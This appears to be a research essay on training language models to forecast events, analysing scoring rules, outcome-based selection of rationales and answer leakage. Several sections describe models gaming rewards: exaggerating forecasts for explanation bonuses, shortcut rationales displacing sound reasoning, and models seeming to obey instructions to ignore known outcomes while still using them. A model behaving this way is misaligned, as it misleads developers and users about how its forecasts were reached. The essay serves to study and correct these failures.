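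A proper score can also give a model too little reason to look for an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* asks for a name and a probability that the name is right. The reward based on the Brier score is 1 − (1 − f)² for a right answer and −f² for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model says so honestly, the average reward works out at

q(2q − q²) − (1 − q)q² = q².

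A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with zero confidence about 40% of the time.

The team solved this by adding 1 to the reward whenever the answer is right. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly still earns the most on average. But the 5% guess now earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and the model became more accurate with no loss in its Brier score. Rewarding only correct answers gave no incentive for honest confidence, and the resulting model's average Brier reward was negative, which is worse than never answering.

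*FutureWorld* also uses the negative Brier score. Each day for eight days, three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters searched the web and made four forecasts on each of 500 questions due to resolve the next day. An answer without a valid probability received −1, the worst possible reward. The models' calibration improved, although the paper describes its method as GRPO and doesn't mention removing the division. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because eight days is a short run and a model that starts out too cautious improves at first when training makes it bolder.

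The project also had to discard questions whose answers weren't available on time. These made up 35.65% of the total over five days of observation. A proper score trains a model to give accurate probabilities only for the outcomes it trains on. Suppose half of all events happen, and the answer arrives late for 20% of those that happen and 50% of those that don't. Among the questions left, 62% resolve yes, so a model trained on them would learn to forecast 62% instead of 50%. *FutureWorld* doesn't report whether late answers were more common for one outcome than the other.

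### Scoring forecasts at several dates

A single outcome can be used to score more than one forecast. In AlphaBet, the model forecasts the same event on several dates before the event resolves, each time searching the news available on that date. The training set has 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. Each forecast is compared only with other attempts made for that date.

Forecasts made at different times can be scored against the same outcome, and the score stays proper even though the true probability changes. Suppose an event has a 30% chance in January and, after good news, an 80% chance in March. Of all events that look like this one does in January, 30% will happen, and of those that look like it does in March, 80% will, so these are the best forecasts for each month. The score stays proper because each forecast is averaged over a different set of similar cases.

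Ye and colleagues compared this with training on one date per event, using the same events and the same number of forecasts at every training step. The Brier score was 0.626 with several dates and 0.668 with one. The improvement was largest for early forecasts. It was 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the end, and only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates probably help because the model trains on both thin and strong evidence, and has to learn how much confidence each justifies. They don't add independent outcomes, so they can't reduce the role of luck in how each event turned out.

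One version of the model could also carry a notebook of its beliefs from date to date. It scored slightly worse, at 0.630, probably because each forecast was rewarded separately, so training did not reward notes for improving later forecasts.

AlphaBet's tests with swapped evidence give some idea of what the model learned. Other models' scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when they forecast from articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one. Scores improved by about 0.06 when the trained model replaced the untrained one as the reader of the same articles, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into a probability. But the trained model was also better by 0.035 when it saw only the question, so more than half of its advantage as a reader may reflect better default probabilities for each kind of question. The rest suggests that it also used the articles better.

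### What the reward leaves free

Even a proper score judges only the number, so training prefers one argument to another only if the two lead to different forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues found that the model trained without the division mostly avoided extreme forecasts, but its rationales had started to deteriorate. Some switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others broke off mid-word or lapsed into gibberish. Readability had no effect on the Brier score, so the reward did nothing to preserve it.

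For the larger run, the researchers added a second scorer that read the text. It deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and answers with no explanation, and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. These problems became less common, though a few broken phrases remained. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

Ye and colleagues prove that a penalty for bad formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged, provided that a model can make that forecast and still avoid the penalty. A bonus for good explanations is riskier, because the scorer may rate the explanations for some forecasts higher than others. A forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points loses only 0.01 in average Brier score. If a confident rationale received a quality bonus 0.02 larger than a hesitant one, a model could raise its total score by exaggerating its forecast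 by 10 points. Checking that an explanation is present and readable also doesn't establish that it is true.

Mantic's system ties the probability more closely to the reasoning. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight, and a program calculates the probability from them. This lets a reader see which assumptions produced the forecast. But the reward depends only on the final probability, so two mistaken scenarios whose errors cancel out get the same reward as two sound ones.

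The reward also doesn't depend on how much reasoning a rationale contains. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for this kind of training, uses 1,024 questions with 32 forecasts on each. Most of the improvement comes from the first pass through the questions. One of its two models writes about 600 tokens per forecast, and the other writes about 100, or a short paragraph. In *FutureWorld*, the models could also find prediction-market prices while searching. A rationale that copied a price would have earned the same reward as one that reached the same number by weighing evidence.

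Bereket and Leskovec caution that their well-calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the text. The way the score is calculated supports their caution, because an argument that moves a forecast 5 percentage points away from the true probability worsens the score by only 0.0025 on average, and a false statement that doesn't move the forecast has no effect on the score.

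## Whether accurate forecasts come from sound reasoning

Even a proper scoring rule measures only the quality of the forecast, so selecting rationales by outcome can teach sound reasoning only if sound reasoning tends to come with better forecasts. To test whether it does, reviewers have to judge the reasoning separately from the outcome. If they call a rationale sound because its forecast came true, they assume the link they are testing.

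A rationale is sound if it uses evidence available on the forecast date, states that evidence truthfully, and supports its final probability. A reviewer can check all of this on the day of the forecast, and can settle most doubts about the evidence by opening the cited sources. Whether the evidence supports the probability is more a matter of judgement, but there are workable tests. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) ask whether a rationale separates facts from inferences, considers the main competing scenario, and gives some basis for the size of the probability, such as how often similar events happen. Length is not a useful test, and Xu and colleagues warn against using it.

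Reviewers can also compare forecasts on related questions. If a system gives a 40% chance of a strike by November and a 30% chance of one by December, at least one number must be wrong, because a strike by November is also a strike by December. Yuan and colleagues note that systems as good as expert forecasters still contradict themselves in this way, so accuracy on average doesn't guarantee coherent reasoning. Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate, and simply moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them worse.

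### One strike, four cases

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues examine a forecasting question about whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new nationwide strike, lasting at least a week, between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October.

An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 72%. Its main evidence was the union's planned escalation and its president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back." But at the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet first to decide. The agent noted this condition during its research but left it out of its final argument. A stronger system built by FutureSearch, where the researchers work, forecast 30%. It cited progress on five of the union's seven demands,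 the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks after suspending a warning strike, and the Christmas closure. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December, so the question resolved no.

Suppose a reviewer read both rationales before the outcome was known and judged the rationale for the 30% forecast sound and the one for the 72% forecast unsound. The four cases have the following Brier scores.

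| Rationale | No new strike (what happened) | New strike |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, 30% | Sound and right: 0.09 | Sound and wrong: 0.49 |
| Unsound, 72% | Unsound and wrong: 0.52 | Unsound and right: 0.08 |

Selecting by outcome favors the sound rationale in the left column and the unsound one in the right, although the two rationales are the same in both columns. If the true probability was 30%, this method would favor the unsound rationale in three out of ten such disputes.

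An unsound rationale could also have scored better than the sound one in the left column. For example, a third rationale might have based a 10% forecast on a made-up claim that the two sides had already signed an agreement. It would have scored 0.01. A reviewer could have caught the false claim in October by looking for the agreement, but could not have detected it from the resolution.

### The argument for outcome selection

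The argument has two premises: sound rationales lead to better forecasts on average, and selection favours better forecasts. If both are true, selection raises the share of sound rationales.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for problems with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the current share of sound rationales. In a large group, the average weight that standard GRPO gives a sound rationale is

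(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. An unsound rationale gets −p(α − β)/σ. Sound rationales therefore become more likely whenever α is greater than β, however rare they are at the start.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. This is plausible in mathematics, although Wen and colleagues note that untrained models often reach right answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning. When they used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answers, a model trained with rewards for right answers did better than its untrained version, whether each had one attempt at a problem or 1,024. So rewarding right answers seems to improve reasoning in mathematics.

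Selection reliably favours better forecasts only if developers use a proper score and keep it proper, for instance by leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) describes how outcome-based rewards, which should in theory produce calibrated forecasters, damage calibration in practice. Selecting for sound rationales also depends on whether they lead to better forecasts, and by how much.

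The premise that accurate forecasts come from sound reasoning has to hold among rationales that the same model writes on the same question, because pairwise ranking and GRPO compare only those rationales with one another. It could fail there even if better models both reason and forecast better, and even if questions with plenty of news coverage get both better arguments and better forecasts.

One model's rationales for the same question may not differ much. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 125 of them, all eight forecasts fell on the same side of 50%, and the standard deviation within a question averaged 8 percentage points. If the average of the eight forecasts were correct, a spread of that size would add only about 0.006 to the Brier score. Selection would have little variation to choose from, and it would not remove a mistake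 that all eight runs shared.

### What selection does to a mixed pool

Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound, and 55% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones pass a filter for correct forecasts. The filtered pool is then 55% sound. In mathematics, the pass rates might be 95% and 10%, which would make the filtered pool about 90% sound. The contrast is similar under GRPO, where the formula above gives a sound rationale an average weight of 0.10 with the forecasting rates and 0.85 with the mathematical ones.

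Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training and approach 1, but in forecasting, luck limits how wide it can get. If every event had a true probability of 70%, even a perfect forecaster would be on the right side of 50% only 70% of the time. If another forecaster also said 70%, but for bad reasons, selecting rationales by outcome would achieve nothing.

Each round of selection multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by α/β, which is 55/45 in the example, so even a small gap between α and β can add up over several rounds.

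| Rounds | Sound rationales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Selecting rationales by forecast outcome takes about eleven rounds to achieve what one round achieves in mathematics. Each round needs new questions whose outcomes are unrelated to the earlier ones, because selecting again on the old outcomes would pass the same rationales. The model also has to apply the same way of reasoning to the new questions.

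Repeated selection amplifies an advantage for unsound rationales as much as it amplifies one for sound rationales. If unsound rationales pass 55% of the time and sound ones 45%, ten rounds reduce the sound share from 50% to 12%.

A mixture of reasoning habits is more realistic. Suppose 49% of the rationales are sound and have correct forecasts 55% of the time, 49% are careless and have correct forecasts 45% of the time, and 2% use a shortcut that gives correct forecasts 60% of the time. The shortcut might be to base the forecast on how often that type of question resolves yes, then invent an argument for it. An honest analysis of limited evidence could easily produce correct forecasts less often than this shortcut.

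| Rounds | Sound | Careless | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 10 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 40 | 43% | 0% | 57% |

A developer who read a sample of rationales after ten rounds would find them much improved and might reasonably decide to continue. The forecasts would keep improving, but the reasoning would get worse, because few careless rationales would be left to remove and the filter would now be replacing sound ones with shortcuts.

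### Evidence that better reasoning improves forecasts

There is decent evidence that reasoning affects accuracy. In a randomized trial that Liptay and colleagues cite, training people in ten principles of good forecasting made them 6–12% more accurate. Chai and colleagues trained a language model on grades for its reasoning, without using outcomes, and its forecasts also became more accurate.

False beliefs also seem to make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares how well models remember past facts related to a question with how far their forecasts are from market prices. Forecasts were further from market prices when models confidently misremembered those facts than when they didn't remember them. This is a correlation, and it measures forecasts against market prices instead of outcomes. But a reviewer can check for false memories before the question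 resolves, so the finding is useful evidence for the premise that accurate forecasts come from sound reasoning.

One of Chai and colleagues' examples shows how correcting a single misreading can change a forecast. The question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. The model found a daily high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, looked up the creation time, and lowered its forecast in steps to 45%. The question resolved no. (The model had also looked at a market price that favoured no, so the correction may not deserve all the credit.)

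Asking for more structured reasoning has had mixed results. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that builds each forecast in a fixed structure and produces an auditable report. The system was more accurate than strong agents without the structure and than forecasts implied by market prices. In the WorldReasoner benchmark, however, agents that had to draw a diagram of causes and effects were right 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for agents that only searched.

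All this bears on whether better reasoning leads to better forecasts. Outcome selection instead uses the forecast to judge the reasoning, so it works only to the extent that a good forecast indicates a sound rationale.

### Sources and causes in right and wrong forecasts

In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly. Their benchmark has 345 resolved questions, mostly yes/no. An agent forecasts as of a date halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, and a filter hides every article published after that date. For the main comparison, they ran six models on 120 of the questions. For each model, they excluded questions that opened before its training cutoff, leaving 525 forecasts in each setting.

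After each question resolved, another AI agent collected articles about what had happened and explained the outcome. A further agent turned the explanation into a reference graph of dated events, each scored for its influence on the outcome. Chi and colleagues then compared the forecasts with this material on two measures. Source precision is the share of a forecasting agent's sources that are also among the articles collected afterwards. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events in the reference graph that also appear in the forecasting agent's own graph, described in similar words and dated within a week of the reference date.

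| Setting | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and causal graph | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and causal graph | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Causal graph without search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |

With search alone, the sources behind right and wrong forecasts were almost equally relevant, so keeping only the correct forecasts would have raised average source precision from 63.0% to 63.7%. With the causal graph, the same selection would have raised it from 57.4% to 62.6%, a worthwhile improvement.

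The gap is larger with the graph because source precision fell by 13.5 points for incorrect forecasts. For correct forecasts, it was about the same as without the graph, so the graph didn't help agents find better sources when they were right. The drop may have a technical cause. An agent that recorded no sources got a precision of zero, and a few such runs among the incorrect forecasts could widen the gap considerably.

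The result also varies by model. Correct forecasts were ahead by 29.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro but behind by 3.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had only 21 incorrect forecasts. Chi and colleagues treat these splits as exploratory. All of the comparisons also mix different questions, so part of any gap may come from some questions being easier both to research and to answer.

The biggest difficulty is that the agents that compiled the reference material knew the outcome. In the Nigerian strike example, an agent explaining why no strike happened will collect articles about negotiations, grace periods and the December agreement. A forecaster who relied on the negotiations in October would match those articles and also be right. One who relied on reports of branches voting to continue would match fewer of them and be wrong, even if that was a reasonable use of the news at the time. If the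 union had walked out, the collection would probably have included the articles about the votes. Correct forecasts therefore score higher on this measure partly because they were correct, which inflates the gap between them and incorrect forecasts. The gap with search alone is small despite this inflation, which makes it more striking.

Another problem with key-event recall is that the reference graph runs up to the resolution, so some of its most important events may come after the forecast date. A forecaster could have missed the December agreement without any fault in reasoning, which helps explain why recall was so low everywhere. Agents with live web access, which could by then contain the answers, were right 88.8% of the time but recalled only 10.5% of key events. Agents restricted to news from before the last day were right less often, at 74.7%, but recalled more key events, at 14.4%.

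Human reviewers checked 492 of the reference events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a source that didn't support the event, a wrong date or an event that never happened, and left the rest undecided. They didn't check every causal link or influence score. Chi and colleagues therefore call the graphs approximate references and say the graphs don't establish what caused the outcome.

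Dividing forecasts into correct and incorrect also discards information about confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 67.3% of the time with search and 58.2% with search and a graph, but its Brier scores were nearly the same, at 0.181 and 0.182. A study of outcome selection would do better to compare the reasoning behind forecasts with good and bad Brier scores.

### Forecasts with errors and without

Chai and colleagues looked for reasoning errors in 150 research records from advanced agents on 30 live Polymarket questions, and verified the errors by hand. The agents overstated evidence, treated forecasting as a search for an answer, reasoned illogically and changed their probabilities without good grounds. They picked the right outcome at "comparable" rates whether or not their records contained an error.

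The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal errors of process. This is true of a single outcome, but the experiment is too small to show it for outcomes in general. Suppose half of the 150 records contained errors and agents were right about 70% of the time. If every record were independent, the difference in accuracy between records with and without errors would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But the records share 30 outcomes, with about five records per question. If agents on the same question were always right or wrong together, the margin would be closer to 33 points.

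Both margins are wider than the 10-point gap in the 55% and 45% example. The finding is therefore consistent with errors having no effect on accuracy, but also with an effect large enough that ten rounds of selection would raise the share of sound rationales in a pool from 50% to 88%. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap would require about 390 independent forecasts of each kind, or 780 questions with one forecast each.

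Scoring answers only as right or wrong makes reasoning errors look more harmless than they are. An agent that overstates its evidence and moves from 70% to 90% stays on the same side of 50%, so its answer is scored the same. Some errors may also have had no effect on the final forecast. In the Nigerian case, the Opus agent concluded that the warning strike already satisfied the question, then corrected this two steps later, before forecasting, because the strike had begun too early to count. A reviewer could still list the first conclusion as an error.

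### Research and judgement

FutureSearch's benchmark BTF-2, like AlphaBet's tests with swapped evidence, separates finding information from weighing it. It has 1,417 questions from October to December 2025 and a fixed archive of about 15 million web documents, so agents can research the same question under the same conditions. Liptay and colleagues first let each model do its own research, then gave all the models identical summaries prepared in advance. The Brier scores were as follows.

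| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it could search, but Gemini did better when all the models had the same evidence. Opus apparently led because it found information that the summaries had missed. Its lead in overall accuracy would therefore have been a misleading guide to which model reasoned best from given facts. Grok's score with its own research covers only 1,300 questions.

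Another of their cases shows a failure of research and a failure of judgement on the same question, which was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to get the bill passed. In its first run, the Opus agent made 17 searches about the bill's number and procedure, never came across the summit, and forecast 30%. In a second run, it found the summit but gave it little weight and forecast 35%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. The Brier scores were 0.49 and 0.42, so the two failures received nearly the same penalty. FutureSearch's stronger system had called the summit a powerful catalyst and forecast 70%.

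To see what distinguishes the stronger system, Liptay and colleagues had Gemini rank ten features of good forecasting by their prominence in each rationale. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong was prominent in 37.8% of the stronger system's rationales and 9.5% of the Opus agent's. The stronger system also paid more attention to other perspectives and unlikely shocks. These differences fit the view that accuracy comes with awareness of one's own blind spots. But the stronger system also structures its rationales differently, which made two of the ten features impossible to compare fairly, and a consideration's prominence in the text doesn't show that it affected the forecast.

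The accuracy gap between the two systems is too small for filtering to favor the stronger one much. On the questions both completed, the stronger system had a Brier score of 0.119 and the Opus agent 0.130. The proper filter that keeps each rationale with a probability of 1 minus its Brier score would keep 88.1% of the stronger system's rationales and 87.0% of the Opus agent's. If the two systems supplied equal numbers of rationales, 50.3% of those kept would come from the stronger system.

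Expert human forecasters also read the Opus agent's rationales on 130 questions where it had done worst, either outright or relative to the stronger system. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning on only 24. The researchers reran the agent and counted only errors it repeated, so the total excludes occasional slips. Even so, it suggests that most bad scores came from surprising outcomes, or from weaknesses that experts didn't consider serious. A developer who discarded all 130 rationales would have thrown away many sound ones.

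Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts didn't look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. Without knowing how common those were, we can't tell from the figures how well selection works. If 5% of the other 1,287 rationales contained errors of the same kind, discarding the 130 would lower the share with errors from 6.2% to 5%. If 18% did, about the same rate as among the 130, discarding the 130 would leave the share about the same. The choice of questions may also have been influenced by hindsight. Comparing the agent with a better forecaster was meant to guard against this, but the comparison also used the outcomes, so it picked cases in which the better forecaster's reasons had turned out well.

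### Whether bad habits lose in the end

A good defense of outcome selection is that training covers thousands of questions about unions, governments, companies and courts, so a model doesn't have to learn about threats from one strike in Nigeria. Under a proper scoring rule, a habit of misusing evidence should lower the model's average score, even if it sometimes helps.

The reply is convincing for large errors. Suppose people carry out 40% of threats like the union's, and a model that takes them at face value forecasts 72%. This error adds 0.10 to the model's average Brier score, enough to reach the usual threshold for significance after about 36 independent questions. An error of 5 percentage points would take well over a thousand questions to reach the same threshold.

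Selecting rationales by forecast accuracy can weed out unsound shortcuts if the questions are varied enough. A model that learns "unions rarely carry out their threats" from one country's strikes will do badly once the questions include unions that do. But some shortcuts work on nearly every question a developer can collect. Most dramatic events don't happen by their deadline, and a model that relies on this can attach almost any argument to a low forecast without hurting its score. Training on more questions of the same sort would reinforce the shortcut. To expose it, developers would need enough questions where the shortcut and the evidence support different forecasts to affect the average score.

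Selection can also favor sound reasoning only if at least one sampled rationale contains it. If every rationale on the Brazilian bill had overlooked the summit, the best score would still have gone to whichever happened to give the highest forecast. Sampling more rationales helps only if the model sometimes reasons correctly and those rationales lead to recognizably better forecasts.

Researchers could test the reply, though collecting the data would be expensive. They would have one model write several rationales for each of 800 or more varied questions, and have reviewers grade every rationale before the outcome was known. After the questions resolved, they would compare the scores of sound and unsound rationales within each question. This would measure the pass rates that were assumed in the arithmetic above, including how often unsound rationales outscore sound ones.

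Researchers would then compare a copy of the model trained on rationales chosen by outcome with a copy trained on rationales chosen at random, a comparison missing from the Berkeley team's study. Both copies would forecast new questions, and reviewers would grade the rationales without knowing which copy had written them. If outcome selection teaches sound reasoning, the first copy should cite its evidence more accurately and draw better-supported conclusions from it, even on questions where both copies give the same probability.

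## Rationales written to fit a number or a known outcome

A reviewer can check a rationale's facts and logic without learning whether the model used that argument to reach its forecast. If it didn't, people often call the text a rationalization, but they use that word for at least three different faults. The question of whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March can illustrate all of them.

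In an after-the-fact rationale, the model bases its 5% forecast on how rarely companies file by a given date, then justifies it with a paragraph about slow preparations. In a leaked rationale, training data or a misdated article has already revealed that no filing came, and the model writes the same paragraph to justify that answer. In a one-sided rationale, the model does derive its 5% from the argument, but the argument omits every sign that a filing was near, because training rewarded confident rationales whenever the outcome agreed with them.

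The same rationale, word for word, could have led to the forecast, been written afterwards to fit the number, or been written after the outcome had leaked. A rationale written to fit the number gets the same score as that number, so selecting by outcome neither favours nor removes it. Selection does favour leaked rationales, because their forecasts almost always resolve correctly.

### A leak wins on every question

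Suppose 5% of a model's rationales rest on leaked answers and always pass the filter, while the others pass 18% of the time, which is the overall pass rate in the Berkeley pipeline. Out of 1,000 rationales, 50 leaked ones and 171 others pass, so the filter raises the leaked share from 5% to 23%.

Leaked rationales' share of the selected text in later rounds depends on the source of the leak. If the model knows the answers to 5% of the questions, the share stays at 23% as long as each round uses fresh questions. If the leak comes from a habit, such as searching for articles published after the forecast date, training makes the habit more common. At the same pass rates, the share would rise to 62% after two rounds and 90% after three.

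The Berkeley team's cap on distance from the crowd would remove many of the leaked rationales. If the crowd says 40% and the question resolves no, a leaked forecast of 2% is 38 points away, and the cap discards it. A forecast that close to the outcome can pass only if the crowd was nearly certain too. If the cap stopped four fifths of the leaked rationales, 10 would remain alongside the 171 others, making up 5.5% of the total. The cap probably mattered, since all the training questions had resolved by June 2023 and one of the two models that wrote the rationales, GPT-4-1106-Preview, had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023. But it can't stop a leak that shifts the forecast only slightly. For example, a model with partial knowledge of the outcome might forecast 30% when the crowd says 40%, and its rationale would pass.

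Using a proper score does not protect against selecting rationales written by a model that already knew the outcome. On a question with true probability q, the best forecaster who doesn't know the outcome has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), all of it due to chance, while a model that knows the outcome can score 0. When q is 50%, knowing the outcome improves the expected score by 0.25, whereas correcting an honest error of 10 percentage points improves it by only 0.01. This is how a proper score is meant to behave, because the right probability for a forecaster who knows the outcome is 0 or 1.

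A leaked rationale also scores better than honest ones on every question. Suppose three honest rationales forecast 30% and a fourth comes from a model that has seen the answer. Under GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the leaked rationale gets a weight of +0.067 if the answer is no (it forecasts 2%) and +0.367 if the answer is yes (it forecasts 98%). The honest ones get a negative weight either way. Telling two honest forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions, but training can pick up a leak quickly because its advantage is so consistent.

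Developers usually guard against leaks more carefully in testing than in training. For their reinforcement-learning paper, Turtel and colleagues screened the test questions for leaks because their search service could get an article's date wrong, but they describe no similar check on the training questions. Screening only the test set protects the reported scores, but it leaves any leaks in the training set, and selecting rationales with correct forecasts can then increase the share of training examples that contain leaks.

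When a model fails a problem, *STaR* gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there, a step it calls rationalization. This is fairly safe in arithmetic, because a correct answer follows from the problem. In forecasting, the outcome doesn't follow from the evidence available beforehand, so a rationale written backwards from it will make a surprise look predictable. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies reasoning written backwards from an answer, and warns of explanations that merely justify an answer the model was already committed to.

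### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Most resolved questions predate a modern model's knowledge cutoff. Developers could use far more of them if they could instruct the model to forget the answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that works.

They gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff, so every model could have trained on the answers. The other 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff, so that no model could have trained on theirs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and compared the Brier scores on the two sets. If the models had followed the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both.

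The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily covered events, such as elections, too thoroughly to ignore them.

People forecasting on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier and later sets, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. This comparison isn't quite fair to the models, since people answered soon after each question opened, while a model that obeyed would have been forecasting 2025 from the end of 2022. A second check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither could know, they scored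 0.23 and 0.21. This is convincing evidence that the models were using remembered outcomes.

GPT-4o checked the rationales for contradictions and references to later events, and rarely found either. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgements on a sample of 36.

| | Three "reasoning-optimized" models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap in Brier score, direct answer | 0.086 | 0.064 |
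| Remaining gap in Brier score, written rationale | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Rationales free of later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Rationales that passed the logic check | 99.4% | 96.7% |

One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and forecast 4%. The question resolved no. A remembered outcome could explain why the forecast was lower than the anchor, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome might also have said 4%. The leak can be detected only from scores over many questions, which is why Li and colleagues advise against trusting a rationale that shows no sign of it.

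### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

The models with the cleanest text had the largest gaps, and Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning explains both. In their account, training rewards a model for following instructions in its text and for getting the answer right. These goals conflict when the model has memorized the outcome, so it learns to earn both rewards with an argument that appears to follow the instructions but leads to the memorized answer.

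This is plausible, but the simplest alternative explanation is that the three models had memorized more outcomes. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are large, capable models, while the other group includes the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. A model that has memorized more outcomes can leak more of them, regardless of how training has affected the way it argues.

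The grouping is also doubtful, because the study counts OpenAI's two open models as non-reasoning although OpenAI trained them to reason with reinforcement learning. The difference between the groups also hardly depends on the written rationale. It was 0.022 with a prompt for a direct answer and 0.030 with a prompt for reasoning, though this isn't decisive because some of these models reason privately before a direct answer. The difference in cleanliness, 98.8% against 98.2%, is one rationale in about 170.

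A better test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. R1 and the original V3 would make a reasonable pair because DeepSeek built them on the same base model, but the study used the later V3.2. Even comparing R1 with the original V3 would measure only the effect of general reasoning training. To learn what outcome selection does, researchers would have to train a model on resolved forecasting questions and measure the gap on both sides of its cutoff, before and after that training.

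Research on other tasks does support a more general worry, that models may write rationales after the fact. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, finds that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model's reasoning affects its final answer, or that a separate verifier can reach an answer from that reasoning. But a model could write after-the-fact rationales without remembering any outcomes, so this finding does not show that models rely on remembered outcomes.

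### Seeing the same question twice

Training can also create a leak where there was none, which is why Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once.

On the first pass, the model forecasts before the outcome has affected its weights, so the score is a real test of its forecasting. Every later pass uses the same outcome. If a question with a true probability of 30% resolved no, a lower forecast scores better each time, and the model moves towards 0% on that question while its reward approaches the maximum. If it then says 0% on new questions of the same kind, its average Brier score will be 0.30, compared with 0.21 if it had said 30%.

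*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* contrasts forecasting with mathematics, where a memorized answer is still correct if the same problem comes up again. Two forecasting questions with identical evidence can resolve differently. The paper also notes that a model gains nothing from searching or reasoning when it already has the answer, so training on such questions doesn't strengthen either skill.

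Repeated passes over the same data degrade the rationales as well as the forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rationales on every pass, so by the second pass it can write them to fit an outcome it has already learned. DPO reuses the same texts, so the model can memorize which rationale was preferred. The DPO baseline in Turtel and colleagues' paper made four passes through its data.

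The order of the questions matters for a similar reason. A question about a new president's cabinet reveals who won the election. If the model trains on that question before the one about the election, the election result leaks even in a single pass.

### Confident stories that came true

A model can learn to argue only one side without any leak. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model writes three rationales. A balanced one ends with a forecast of 70%, one that argues only for yes ends with 95%, and one that argues only for no ends with 5%. The developer keeps only rationales whose forecasts have a Brier score below 0.05.

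The balanced rationale never passes, because its best possible score is 0.09. The rationale arguing for yes passes 70% of the time, and the one arguing for no passes 30% of the time. The training set therefore contains only one-sided rationales whose forecasts resolved correctly.

A model that imitated this set would argue for yes seven times in ten and for no the other three. Its forecasts would average 68%, so a developer who combined many of them would get an excellent score of 0.21. But a customer who read one rationale would see the arguments for only one side and get a forecast with an expected score of 0.38.

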